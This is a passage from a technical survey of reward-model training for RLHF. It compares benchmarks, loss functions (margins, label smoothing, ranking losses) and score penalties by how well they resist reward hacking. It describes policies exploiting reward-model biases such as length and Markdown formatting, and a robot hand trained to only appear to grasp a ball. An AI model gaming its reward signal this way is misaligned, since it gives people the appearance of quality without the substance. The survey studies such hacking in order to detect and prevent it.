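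Each answer in RM-Bench comes in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. The reward model with the best overall average chose the correct answer 74.7% of the time when both answers had the same style. When the wrong answer had the more elaborate style, the model's accuracy was 46.6%, worse than guessing. The second figure is more relevant to reward hacking because a policy can easily add length and formatting.

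*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the task harder by having the reward model pick one correct answer out of four, so guessing yields 25%. Its 1,865 prompts cover six domains: factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and ties. About 70% of the prompts are previously unpublished questions from real users. Leading models scored 20 or more points lower than on the original RewardBench. More specialised benchmarks include reWordBench, which tests robustness to changes like typos.

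The ties domain contains questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. Every correct answer should score higher than every wrong one, and the gap between correct and wrong answers should be larger than the spread among correct ones. Unlike most benchmarks, this one tests the size of the score gaps as well as their sign. A reward model that scores "red" far above "green" would push a policy towards always answering "red", with no gain in quality.

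### From accuracy to policy results

Accuracy predicts the results of best-of-n sampling quite well when n is small. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose among 16 answers to questions from seven test sets, including mathematics, coding and general knowledge. The models' average scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the average quality of the answers they picked. But best-of-16 has a KL of only about 1.8, so the result is weak evidence about heavily optimised policies.

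The link between benchmark scores and policy performance was much weaker with PPO. Malik and colleagues trained policies with 17 reward models and averaged each policy's results over nine tasks. The worst reward models produced worse policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark all produced policies that performed about the same. Even top-scoring reward models often failed to improve the policy if they started from a different base model than the policy did. They reported the best checkpoint from each run, which hides any later decline. They conclude that good benchmark accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for successful RLHF.

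Other studies disagree about how strong the link is. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 between RM-Bench accuracy and the results of PPO-trained policies, against 0.21 for RewardBench, but they had only four reward models and neither correlation was statistically significant at the 5% level. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found a negative correlation between RewardBench scores and RLHF results among the top models. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found a weak positive correlation, but reward models of similar accuracy produced quite different policies. It warned that accuracy may not reflect over-optimisation. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that its own benchmark tracks best-of-n and PPO results better than earlier ones. It also criticises studies that judge policies indirectly, for example by using a language model's verdicts without giving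 it criteria suited to the task.

Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that proxy reward models with the same held-out loss were equally robust to best-of-1,000 sampling, regardless of their size and amount of training data. This offers some support for accuracy-like measures, but all the proxies were trained with the same recipe, so the relation may not hold across different objectives.

### Score variance and the speed of learning

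Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that this spread can determine how fast a policy improves. The paper measures it as reward variance, the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to the policy's own answers to a prompt. Reinforcement learning raises an answer's probability according to how far it scores above the policy's average. If all the likely answers score between 0.50 and 0.51, their probabilities barely change, so the policy improves slowly even if the reward model ranks the answers perfectly.

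They prove that the time needed to raise the average true reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to $(\text{variance})^{-1/3}$. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times as long. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small training steps. In a simpler setting, where the policy has a separate parameter for every answer, they also show that a perfectly accurate reward model can improve the policy arbitrarily slowly, while an almost completely inaccurate one can be much faster because it gives one good answer a far higher score than all the others.

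One experiment trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model policy with several proxy reward models, using ArmoRM, a strong open reward model, as the gold model. It also included a reward model made by squeezing the gold scores together without changing their order. This model had perfect accuracy, but its variance was only 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the trained proxies. The policy's gold score rose more slowly with it than with the trained proxies, which ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own answer pairs correctly. In the first couple of epochs, training with one proxy raised the gold score more than training with the unaltered gold model.

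After one epoch, the correlation between a reward model's variance and the rise in the gold score was 0.83. The correlation for accuracy on answers from other models was −0.51, partly because of the artificial reward model. A simple average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation, at 0.94.

High variance speeds up learning whether or not the scores are right. In a second experiment, a public reward model with 2 billion parameters had the highest variance for every policy, and training with it produced the largest rise in its own score. However, the model was inaccurate and did not produce the highest gold scores. In the first experiment, the policies trained with proxies also levelled off sooner than the one trained on the gold model, and their gold scores could fall with longer training.

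Low reward variance is a second reason slow learning can be mistaken for robustness to hacking. If a new objective lowers the variance, gold reward may not decline within a fixed number of steps simply because the policy hasn't moved far. Rescaling the scores removes only part of the difference in variance between reward models. Multiplying all scores by $c$ multiplies the variance by $c^2$, so Razin and colleagues first put their reward models on a common scale, but large differences in variance remained. Training has to continue until the policies reach similar KL divergences, and preferably until gold reward starts to fall in at least one run.

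### Judging the finished policy

An experimenter can test whether people like a policy's answers by showing them answers from two policies and asking which they prefer. A gold model can't establish this. But people can be misled too. Gao and colleagues mention a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. A policy trained on human preferences may similarly learn to write answers that seem right to its evaluators.

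Many studies replace human evaluators with a language model, which is much cheaper, but this judge may share a bias with the reward model. Liu and colleagues point to evidence that length and style sway language-model judges. If the reward model also overrates long answers, hacking can raise the policy's win rate. This risk is greatest when the judge also supplied the reward model's training labels.

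Experimenters can correct an evaluation for known biases. Liu and colleagues measured how far four policies' scores fell on a chat benchmark when the evaluation controlled for length and Markdown. Scores fell less for policies trained with reward models that did better on RM-Bench's hard chat pairs. Such corrections cover only the features that experimenters think to include. Tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems, avoid stylistic bias, but they can't reveal hacking in tone or apparent helpfulness.

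Researchers can also compare final policies by their win rates under a gold reward model, as Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) do in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. This gives an independent check on the proxy, but any biases in the gold model affect the comparison.

### Ranking the evidence

Gold-model curves are the most direct evidence about hacking if they compare objectives at equal KL and extend past the peak in gold score. They show how the proxy and gold scores diverge and how much quality the policy loses. Human ratings at several levels of optimisation, like those Stiennon and colleagues collected, would be better, but they are too expensive for most studies.

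Evaluations of a finished policy are the second-strongest evidence. They show whether the whole procedure produced good answers, and human evaluators can catch errors that a gold model and the proxy both make. But a single win rate doesn't show whether the policy is still improving or already getting worse, and a higher win rate may reflect faster learning rather than less hacking. Among these evaluations, human preferences deserve the most weight. A language-model judge deserves the least if length or style could explain the result and its scores haven't been corrected for them.

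Accuracy is the least useful measure of resistance to hacking. Low accuracy is a good reason to reject a reward model, but a gain of a few points may come with either more hacking or less. The source of the test answers also matters. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, reward models that were accurate on other models' answers but inaccurate on the policy's own tended to cause reward hacking.

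## Margins, graded labels and other shapes of the ranking loss

The simplest changes to the pairwise loss keep the same comparisons and network but change how the loss depends on the gap between the two scores. Some use extra information about how strongly people preferred one answer, while others only change the shape of the loss function. Most of the evidence for these changes is ranking accuracy, though a few studies also trained policies.

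### Adding a margin

The margin loss subtracts an amount $m$ from the score gap $\Delta$ before applying the sigmoid:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma(\Delta-m).$$

Under the pairwise loss, a pair with a gap of 1 has a loss of 0.31 and a gradient weight of 0.27. With $m=1$, the sigmoid's input is 0, so the loss rises to 0.69 and the weight to 0.50, the same values the pairwise loss gives two equal scores. The weight doesn't fall back to 0.27 until the gap reaches 2.

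Margins therefore push gaps wider, sometimes wider than the labels justify. Suppose a fraction $q$ = 73% of labellers prefer answer A to answer B, and the dataset contains all their votes. The pairwise loss is lowest at a gap of about 1, which reproduces the 73%. With a margin on every vote, the best gap satisfies

$$q\,\sigma(m-\Delta)=(1-q)\,\sigma(m+\Delta).$$

For $m=1$ this gives a gap of about 1.64, which corresponds to 84% agreement. If the two answers start out equally likely and the KL penalty has strength $\beta=0.5$, the optimal policy now writes A about 27 times as often as B, instead of 7 times. Comparing the two losses at the same $\beta$ therefore also compares two strengths of optimisation.

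A margin may matter less than it seems to when the model can separate the pairs perfectly. When the gap $\Delta$ is large, the margin loss is approximately $e^{m}e^{-\Delta}$, so a margin of $m$ has about the same effect as including the pair $e^{m}$ times. In the linear setting that Soudry and colleagues analysed, the gaps grow without limit, and any fixed margin becomes negligible relative to them. The weights should therefore converge to the same direction with or without the margin, although real training stops long before reaching this limit.

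A margin can also vary from pair to pair. For Llama 2, Meta used larger margins for pairs that annotators had rated as further apart. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) reports Meta's finding that the margin made the helpfulness reward model more accurate, especially on pairs whose answers were easier to separate. Meta removed the margin for Llama 3 because it helped less as the amount of preference data grew. One possible reason is that a large dataset already shows which answers are far apart, through how consistently answers like them win or lose.

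### Ties and full rankings

The margin loss also has a statistical interpretation. In 1967 Rao and Kupper extended the Bradley-Terry model to contests that can end in a tie. In their model, A wins with probability $p_A/(p_A+\theta p_B)$, where $\theta\ge 1$ controls how common ties are. Writing each strength as the exponential of a score and setting $m=\log\theta$ gives

$$P(A\text{ wins})=\sigma(\Delta-m),\qquad P(\text{tie})=1-\sigma(\Delta-m)-\sigma(-\Delta-m).$$

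The first expression is the one inside the margin loss. Under this model, a recorded preference means the labeller saw a clear difference, which is stronger evidence than a forced choice. With $m=1$, two equally good answers tie 46% of the time.

A full fit of this model also includes tied pairs, whose loss is lowest when their scores are equal. Many datasets have no ties because annotators had to choose an answer. Training with a margin on these datasets widens score gaps without the tied-pair loss that would keep the scores of similar answers close.

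Full rankings have their own extension of the Bradley-Terry model, named after Plackett and Luce. It treats a ranking as a series of choices: the labeller picks the best of all $K$ answers, then the best of those left, and so on. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\log\frac{e^{r_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}e^{r_j}},$$

where $r_1$ is the score of the top-ranked answer. For three answers with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the two choices have probabilities of 0.67 and 0.73, and the loss is 0.72. With two answers it reduces to the pairwise loss.

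Splitting a ranking into pairs counts the same judgment several times. Nine ranked answers yield 36 pairs but involve only eight successive choices of the best remaining answer. A loss on the full ranking avoids this repetition, but it constrains the constant added to each prompt's rewards and the overall reward scale no more than the pairwise loss does.

### Graded labels as margins or weights

A developer who has collected preference strengths can use them as margins or as weights. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), from NVIDIA, compared the two. For most pairs, three to five annotators rated the preferred answer as slightly better, better or much better. The researchers averaged the three most similar ratings. They dropped pairs on which those three disagreed widely, along with the 22% of samples whose average rounded to zero. This left 6,766 training pairs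 with strengths of 1, 2 or 3.

The margin version subtracts the strength from the gap. The scaled version multiplies the loss by it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{scaled}}=-m\log\sigma(\Delta).$$

Scaling the loss has the same effect as showing the model stronger pairs more often. It doesn't change the best gap for a single pair, because multiplying a loss by a constant doesn't move its minimum. The two versions also act on different pairs, as the gradient weights for a strength of 3 show.

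| Score gap | Pairwise | Margin of 3 | Scaled by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 2.98 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The margin barely changes the weight of a badly misranked pair, while scaling triples it. For a pair that already has a gap of 5, the margin multiplies the weight by about 18. Much of a margin's effect therefore falls on pairs the model already ranks correctly, where accuracy can't improve.

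Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with each loss and measured accuracy on RewardBench. The pairwise and margin losses both reached 91.5%, and the scaled loss reached 92.7%. When they started from a reward model already trained to predict helpfulness ratings, the pairwise loss reached 92.7%, the margin loss 93.0% and the scaled loss 93.7%. The scaled loss gave the highest accuracy both times, but the differences are modest and come from one benchmark.

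They also tried the three losses in direct preference optimisation (DPO), Rafailov and colleagues' method of training a policy without a separate reward model. DPO treats $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_0)$, the scaled log ratio between the policy and its starting point, as an answer's score and applies the pairwise loss to it. The three policies scored between 8.58 and 8.74 on MT-Bench, a chat benchmark with a language-model judge, and their differences on two other chat benchmarks were well within the margins of error. The researchers ran reinforcement learning only with a reward model trained with the scaled loss, so they didn't compare the losses there.

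### Estimating strength without graded labels

Graded labels take more work to collect than choices, and several groups have estimated the strength of preferences in other ways. In *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, Qin, Feng and Yang (2024) first had GPT-4 sort pairs of assistant answers into four levels of preference. Training with the resulting margins raised accuracy on the dataset's test set from 60.8% to 61.7%.

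They then replaced GPT-4's grades with the reward model's average gap over a training batch. Pairs with a gap below this average get the average as their margin, and pairs above it keep the ordinary pairwise loss. Accuracy rose in all 30 combinations of five base models and six datasets. The smallest model had the largest gain, 6.3 points on one dataset, while the largest model gained 0.15 to 0.72 points.

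This margin does not measure how strongly people preferred an answer. If training treats the batch average as fixed at each step, every pair with a gap below the average has a weight of more than 0.5, however wide the gaps have become. With an average of 3, the weight drops from about 0.5 for a pair just below the average to about 0.05 for a pair just above it. The method therefore keeps widening the smaller gaps, which raises the average.

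Qin and colleagues also sampled up to 256 answers per prompt and used reward models of four sizes to pick the best. As the number of answers grew, win rates rose at first, then levelled off or dipped. The best number of answers was 64 for a 410-million-parameter reward model and 8 for a 2.8-billion-parameter one. They discuss these results by model size rather than by loss, so the experiment doesn't show whether the margin delayed the decline.

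In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues at Fudan University (2024) used ten reward models to estimate the strength of each preference. They trained the models on the same assistant dialogues, shown in different orders, and measured strength as the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's, averaged across the models. This average was negative for about a quarter of the training pairs, so the models on average scored the rejected response higher even though they had trained on those labels.

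The estimate tracked GPT-4's judgments well. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 95.6% of the 500 validation pairs with the highest estimated strength, 54.4% of those near zero, and only 16.4% of the 500 lowest. In one pair near zero, the user had requested help with a running routine, and both answers included a question, one about the kind of running the user was interested in and the other about the kind of program the user was looking for.

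The team also sorted the data by strength and trained a separate reward model on each tenth. Models trained on the two weakest tenths did worse than guessing on the validation set, and those trained on the next two did about as well as guessing. Flipping the labels of the weakest pairs made them useful for training.

Wang and colleagues used the average gap as an adaptive margin. Their printed formula puts the margin outside the logarithm, where a fixed number would have no effect on training, so they presumably meant the usual loss, with the margin inside the sigmoid. If so, the adaptive margin also reduces the influence of pairs that are probably mislabeled, because it gives them negative margins. For example, a pair with a gap of −5 and a margin of −5 has a weight of 0.50, compared with 0.99 without the margin.

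Averaging several reward models can detect a label that contradicts the rest of the dataset, but not a bias shared by the whole dataset. If all ten models overrate long answers, a pair in which the longer answer won gets too large a margin, and the final model may learn an even stronger preference for length.

### Soft labels

Label smoothing treats each label as slightly uncertain. With a smoothing parameter $\alpha$, the loss is

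$$\mathcal{L}=-(1-\alpha)\log\sigma(\Delta)-\alpha\log\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big).$$

Label smoothing trains the model as if a fraction $\alpha$ of labellers had picked the other answer. The loss is lowest when the score gap $\Delta$ satisfies $\sigma(\Delta)=1-\alpha$, so for $\alpha=0.1$ the best gap is $\log 9\approx 2.2$, and training narrows any larger gap. Smoothing therefore gives the scores a finite scale, which neither the pairwise loss nor the margin loss does on separable data.

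Smoothing does little to identify wrong labels. It only lowers the weight of a mislabelled pair with a gap of −5 from 0.99 to 0.89. The smoothing parameter is also the same for obvious and contentious pairs unless the developer varies it, whereas real votes differ between them. Wang and colleagues varied it in one version of their method, softening labels only on pairs with a negative estimated strength.

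They tested margins and soft labels together on the tenth of the data with the strongest preferences. With the ordinary loss, the training loss on these pairs quickly approached zero while the validation loss rose. The margin alone helped little, soft labels helped more, and the combination worked best. The formulas suggest a reason. If one smooths the labels of the margin loss itself, the best gap becomes

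$$\Delta=m+\log\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}.$$

For $\alpha=0.1$, the loss is lowest at a score gap of 3.2 for a pair with a margin of 1, and at a gap of 5.2 for a pair with a margin of 3. The margin then sets a target gap instead of pushing the scores apart indefinitely.

On the full dataset, the pairwise and margin-only models had the highest accuracy on the original validation labels, but their accuracy fluctuated on validation sets that GPT-4 had relabelled or checked. Models trained with flipped or softened labels had steadier accuracy. The researchers conclude that the pairwise and margin-only models had fitted label noise that is also present in the original validation set.

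The difference also appeared in PPO training without a KL penalty. The policy's KL divergence rose rapidly and erratically late in training with the pairwise and margin-only reward models, but rose steadily with the three that corrected or softened suspect labels. GPT-4 Turbo judged the policies from all four modified reward models clearly better than the one from standard training on harmful prompts, with smaller gains on ordinary requests. These results favour cleaning the labels over adding a margin. But steady growth in KL doesn't show that quality was steady, and the team didn't plot an independent measure of quality against KL.

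### Comparing preferences with each other

People may not use a rating scale consistently. One annotator's "much better" could be another's "slightly better". Chittepu and colleagues propose asking instead which of two preferences is stronger. If the difference between A and B is clearer than the difference between C and D, then A's lead over B should exceed C's lead over D. Their reward model loss uses the weaker pair's gap as the margin for the stronger pair:

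$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(\Delta_{\text{strong}}-\mathrm{sg}[\Delta_{\text{weak}}]\big).$$

The symbol sg stands for "stop gradient", which means that a training step treats the weaker gap as a fixed number. Without it, the model could lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference.

They tested the idea only in DPO. To stop the loss from exploding, they capped the margins and computed them with a slowly updated copy of the policy. In the main experiments, they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on UltraFeedback and used the dataset's scores, which come from language models, to decide which preferences were stronger. They built the comparisons in two ways. The iterative method compares every preference with two weaker ones, so each serves as the stronger one equally often. The random method pairs preferences at random, so a preference stronger than 90% of the others serves as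 the stronger one about nine times as often as a preference stronger than only 10%.

Each policy's win rate is against an ordinary DPO policy, with UltraRM, a larger reward model trained on UltraFeedback, as the judge. Accuracy here is how often the policy's implied scores ranked held-out pairs correctly.

| DPO training | Accuracy (%) | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No margin | 71.2 | – |
| Fixed margin of 1 | 71.2 | 54.9 |
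| Margin from UltraFeedback scores | 71.9 | 61.3 |
| Loss scaled by UltraFeedback scores | 72.1 | 53.7 |
| Learned margin, iterative | 80.0 | 57.8 |
| Learned margin, random | 71.1 | 62.4 |

The version with the lowest accuracy had the highest win rate, and the one with by far the highest accuracy came third. Chittepu and colleagues suggest that the iterative method fits weak and noisy preferences and, as a result, fits strong ones less well. In this experiment, scaling the loss improved the policy least, although it had produced higher ranking accuracy than the margin in the NVIDIA experiment.

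With only 5,000 preferences and comparisons labelled by GPT-4.1-mini, the random method won 62.2% of the time, compared with 56.9% for margins from scores. This supports collecting comparisons of preferences, but it doesn't show that the method resists reward hacking. In DPO, a larger margin directly trains the policy to move further from its starting point, and a single win rate can't show whether a gain comes from a better objective or from that larger move. UltraRM was also trained on UltraFeedback, so it may share biases with the policies it scores. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that corrects for answer length, the random method won 11.1% of the time and margins from scores won 10.4%, a difference smaller than the uncertainty of about one point on each figure. The lead was larger in the main experiments, at 14.2% compared with 12.4%.

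### Reshaping the curve

Other losses use only the original labels but weight pairs differently depending on the gap between the two responses' scores. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared several of these losses in *Skywork-Reward* by training Gemma-2-27B, an open language model from Google, on about 80,000 pairs and testing it on RewardBench.

The weights in the table measure how strongly a training step widens the gap, and a negative weight means the step narrows it. The settings are illustrative: $T=2$ for temperature, $\gamma=2$ for focal loss, $t=-1$ for the tempered logarithm and $m=2$ for the hinge and squared-error losses.

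| Loss | Formula | Weight at gap −5 | Weight at gap 0 | Weight at gap 5 | RewardBench average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$ | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.007 | 93.8 |
| Temperature | $-\log\sigma(\Delta/T)$ | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 93.7 |
| Focal | $-(1-\sigma(\Delta))^{\gamma}\log\sigma(\Delta)$ | 1.05 | 0.30 | 0.000001 | 93.6 |
| Hinge | $\max(0,\,m-\Delta)$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 93.3 |
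| Tempered logarithm | $\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)^{1-t}\big)/(1-t)$ | 0.00004 | 0.13 | 0.007 | 92.9 |
| Margin mean squared error | $(\Delta-m)^2$ | 14 | 4 | −6 | 92.3 |
| Per-answer cross-entropy | $-\log\sigma(r_c)-\log(1-\sigma(r_r))$ | depends on each score | depends on each score | depends on each score | 87.6 |

Adding a temperature barely changes the pairwise loss, because multiplying all scores by $T$ cancels it. The two losses therefore favour the same rankings, with scores on different scales. The 0.1-point difference between them probably comes from details of optimisation.

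Focal loss concentrates on pairs the model ranks wrongly or narrowly, and almost ignores pairs it ranks correctly by a wide gap. This helps if the hard pairs are informative but hurts if they are mislabelled. A variant that scored 93.4 keeps the pairwise loss unchanged for misranked pairs and reduces the weight only of correctly ranked ones. The tempered logarithm instead gives almost no weight to large errors, such as a pair with a gap of −5, and so in effect treats their labels as wrong.

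Hinge loss stops widening the gap between two scores once it reaches the margin $m$, so it doesn't push scores to grow endlessly. Mean squared error penalises any gap other than $m$, so it pushes towards the same gap whether two responses differ by a corrected typo or a dangerous mistake. It also gives very heavy weight to misranked pairs, including those with wrong labels.

The five highest averages in the comparison are within half a point of each other. RewardBench has 2,985 items, and even a plain accuracy of 94% on that many items would have a standard error of about 0.4 points. These errors partly cancel when models are compared on the same items, but the study gives only one result per loss. The results suggest that none of these alternatives clearly improved on the pairwise loss, though the evidence that it beat all of them is weaker.

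Changing the data made a much larger difference. With the pairwise loss, the same 27-billion-parameter model scored 88.1 when trained on a public mixture of 700,000 pairs and 93.8 when trained on the 80,000 selected pairs. When Liu and colleagues filtered the selection to 66,000 pairs, the score rose to 96.3. They did not release that model because they wanted to test it in RLHF first and could not tell whether such scores reflected overfitting to the benchmark or a better reward signal.

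Two findings support that doubt. The 80,000 pairs included more than 5,000 whose prompts overlapped with RewardBench. Removing them raised the score to 94.3, so the overlap doesn't seem to have inflated the result, but the change was as large as the spread between the five best losses. *HelpSteer2-Preference* also reports that, on RewardBench's harder chat questions, the Skywork model was at most 2.2 points ahead of NVIDIA's best model where humans had supplied the correct labels, but 11 to 19 points ahead where GPT-4 had. Some of the Skywork training data also had GPT-4 labels, which may have distorted the result.

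The comparison of losses involved no policy training, so it did not measure hacking.

### Scoring each answer separately

Per-answer cross-entropy trains a classifier to predict whether a single answer was a winner or a loser, and uses the classifier's output before the sigmoid as the score. Unlike the other losses, it depends on the scores themselves, not only on the gap between them. If the winner scores 2 and the loser 1, the total loss is 1.44, but if they score 0.5 and −0.5, it is 0.95, although the gap is the same. This loss therefore removes the freedom to add an arbitrary constant to all the scores for a prompt.

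Sun and colleagues make the case for this approach in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. They argue that a reward model used to select answers only needs to put them in the right order, so its scores don't have to reproduce Bradley-Terry probabilities. A classifier can do this. If it gives the winner a positive score and the loser a negative one, it must also rank the pair correctly. The same holds for the losses, because

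$$\sigma(r_c)\,\sigma(-r_r)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-r_c}+e^{r_r}+e^{r_r-r_c}}<\frac{1}{1+e^{r_r-r_c}}=\sigma(r_c-r_r).$$

The cross-entropy loss is always larger than the pairwise loss, so a small cross-entropy loss guarantees a small pairwise loss. A developer can also use any standard classification method.

In the Skywork experiment, though, cross-entropy scored more than six points lower than the pairwise loss. Most of the gap came from easy chat questions, where cross-entropy scored 74.9 compared with 95.8. On safety questions it had the highest score of any loss, 94.0 compared with 92.0.

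Both results may come from what the classifier has to learn. An answer's label depends on the answer it is paired with, so a good answer is labelled a loser if the other one was excellent, and a mediocre answer is labelled a winner if the other was bad. The pairwise loss can fit both pairs with one scale of quality, but the classifier has to estimate how strong the other answer was. If all the answers to a prompt come from the same source, better answers win more often and the classifier's scores rank them correctly. The Skywork data, however, mixes pairs from several sources, including many in which both answers came from a strong model. Safety labels depend less on the other answer, since refusing a harmful request is preferable to any harmful answer.

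Sun and colleagues show that a classifier can produce a good ranking, but not that it will do so for every way of choosing pairs. The Skywork result is a warning about mixed datasets and does not refute their argument. Neither the argument nor the result concerns the errors that a policy would exploit.

### Margins and smoothing under optimisation

Yang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on hacking for these losses. They used margins and label smoothing as baselines for their own method, which adds a text-generation loss to the reward model. They first measured ranking accuracy after training on 400,000 or 40,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback. The tests other than Unified-Feedback differ from the training data. The RewardBench rows are for a 7-billion-parameter model, and the rest are for a 2-billion-parameter one.

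| Training pairs | Test | Pairwise | Margin | Smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | Unified-Feedback | 72.1 | 72.0 | 71.5 |
| 400,000 | HHH-Alignment | 73.4 | 75.0 | 72.1 |
| 400,000 | MT-Bench | 71.2 | 72.6 | 71.2 |
| 400,000 | RewardBench | 76.3 | 74.5 | 76.3 |
| 40,000 | Unified-Feedback | 68.8 | 69.6 | 68.5 |
| 40,000 | HHH-Alignment | 70.3 | 69.8 | 68.8 |
| 40,000 | MT-Bench | 69.1 | 71.0 | 71.9 |
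| 40,000 | RewardBench | 68.2 | 62.8 | 72.1 |

Neither the margin nor smoothing helps consistently. On HHH-Alignment, a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the margin raised the score by 1.6 points with the larger dataset and lowered it by half a point with the smaller one. Smoothing did worse than the pairwise loss with both datasets. The big differences in the last row come mainly from reasoning questions, where accuracy was 57.9% with the pairwise loss, 43.6% with the margin and 79.7% with smoothing. The order was reversed for the 2-billion-parameter model trained on the same amount of data, which scored 66.1 on RewardBench with the margin and 61.1 with smoothing.

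For the optimisation experiments, Yang and colleagues trained proxies on 20,000 pairs labelled by the gold model. In best-of-n sampling up to n = 405, the gold scores of some baselines levelled off or fell once the KL divergence passed 4, while their proxy scores kept rising. Yang and colleagues say the margin loss made the reward model somewhat more robust, though less so than their own method did. They don't claim this for smoothing. Best-of-n selection doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, so wider gaps between scores can't explain the margin's benefit.

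In PPO, the baselines' gold scores began to fall early in training while their proxy scores rose. The margin's modest advantage in best-of-n sampling was evidently not enough to prevent over-optimisation under PPO's stronger optimisation pressure. The margin may even be a disadvantage in PPO, because it widens the gaps between rewards and so lets the policy move further under the same KL penalty.

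## Penalties on the size and centre of the scores

Margins and soft labels change how far apart the loss pushes the two scores, but the loss still depends only on the gap between them. A penalty on the scores themselves can fix their zero point or keep them small. Whether the penalty also makes the reward model harder to exploit depends on how it changes what the network learns.

### Centring each pair

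Eisenstein and colleagues added a penalty on the squared sum of a pair's two scores:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma(r_c-r_r)+\lambda\,(r_c+r_r)^2,$$

where $r_c$ and $r_r$ are the scores of the preferred and rejected answers and $\lambda$ is a small positive number. (Their paper states the objective as something to maximise but gives the penalty a plus sign, which would reward large sums. This is evidently a slip.) They wanted to make the scores of several reward models comparable, not to defend against hacking.

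A pair with scores of 101 and 100 and a pair with scores of 0.5 and −0.5 both have a gap of 1, so both have a pairwise loss of 0.31. Their squared sums are 40,401 and 0. With $\lambda=0.001$, the penalty is about 40 for the first pair and 0 for the second. Subtracting 100.5 from both scores in the first pair removes its penalty without changing the pairwise loss, so a very small $\lambda$ is enough to centre the scores.

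The penalty therefore removes the free constant for each prompt, but it doesn't fix the scale. Scores of 50 and −50 sum to zero just as 0.5 and −0.5 do, and they have a lower pairwise loss. If every answer appears in only one pair, the scores can keep growing as long as each pair still sums to zero.

When a ranking has three or more answers, the penalty also limits the scale of the scores. If three answers score 1, 0 and −1, the three pairs sum to 1, 0 and −1, and the squares of those sums add up to 2. Multiplying the scores by ten raises that total to 200. The total is zero only when all three scores are zero.

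A large $\lambda$ would cause trouble, because the penalty pushes a pair of excellent answers and a pair of terrible ones towards the same centre. The reward model scores each answer separately, so it can't give both pairs the same centre and also give good answers consistently high scores. Per-answer cross-entropy has the same problem.

With a single reward model, adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores changes neither the response that best-of-n sampling picks nor the optimal policy, so removing these constants can't reduce hacking directly. Any protection has to come from a side effect on the network's features.

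### The norm-dispersion diagnosis

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, argue that such a side effect exists. They write the score, the head's weight vector $\eta$ times the hidden state $\phi$, as

$$r=\lVert\eta\rVert\,\lVert\phi\rVert\cos\psi,$$

where $\psi$ is the angle between the two vectors and the double bars denote a vector's length, or norm. The score gap has the same form, with the difference between the two hidden states in place of $\phi$.

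The pairwise loss rewards a wider gap between the two scores, which can come from any of the three factors. Hong and colleagues initialised the head with a norm of about 1 and found that it stayed within about 2% of 1 after training, across four base models with four random seeds each. But the distance between the hidden states of preferred and rejected answers grew throughout training in both models they tracked. The distances also became more spread out, with a long tail of pairs very far apart.

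They conclude that pairwise training spreads out the norms of the hidden states, and that this spread is the main cause of what they call over-optimisation. An unfamiliar answer may then have a hidden state with an unusual norm and receive an extreme score. They compare this to over-confidence in classifiers, whose outputs keep growing even after they predict the right class.

"Over-optimisation" here means that the reward model becomes more accurate on data like its training set while its accuracy on other data stalls or falls. This is overfitting in the reward model, and it can happen before anyone trains a policy.

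The head may have stayed steady because of the training settings. The main experiments used 51,200 pairs in batches of 128, or 400 steps per pass, and a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ for the 3-billion-parameter models. An Adam-type optimiser would move each head weight by roughly 0.001 at most, while a typical weight starts at around 0.02. If the head learned faster, more of the growth might happen there instead of in the hidden states.

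### A penalty on the batch's mean score

Hong and colleagues' remedy is batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation (BSR). For a batch of $B$ pairs, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{pairwise}}+\lambda\left(\frac{1}{2B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\big(r_{i,c}+r_{i,r}\big)\right)^{2}.$$

The expression in the large brackets is the mean of all $2B$ scores in the batch. With one pair per batch, BSR is a quarter of Eisenstein and colleagues' penalty. With larger batches, it constrains each pair less, because one pair's high scores can cancel another's low ones.

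It is not obvious how BSR restrains outliers. Its gradient is $\bar r/B$ for every score, where $\bar r$ is the batch mean, so an outlier gets the same push as an ordinary score. Hong and colleagues explain the effect with a gradient that pushes each score back in proportion to its own size, but that is the gradient of a different penalty, the mean of the squared scores. In a batch with scores of 10, −10, 1 and −1, BSR is zero, whereas the mean of the squares is 50.5.

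BSR does act on outliers indirectly. Averaged over randomly drawn batches, the penalty inside the loss equals

$$\mu^2+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(m)}{B},$$

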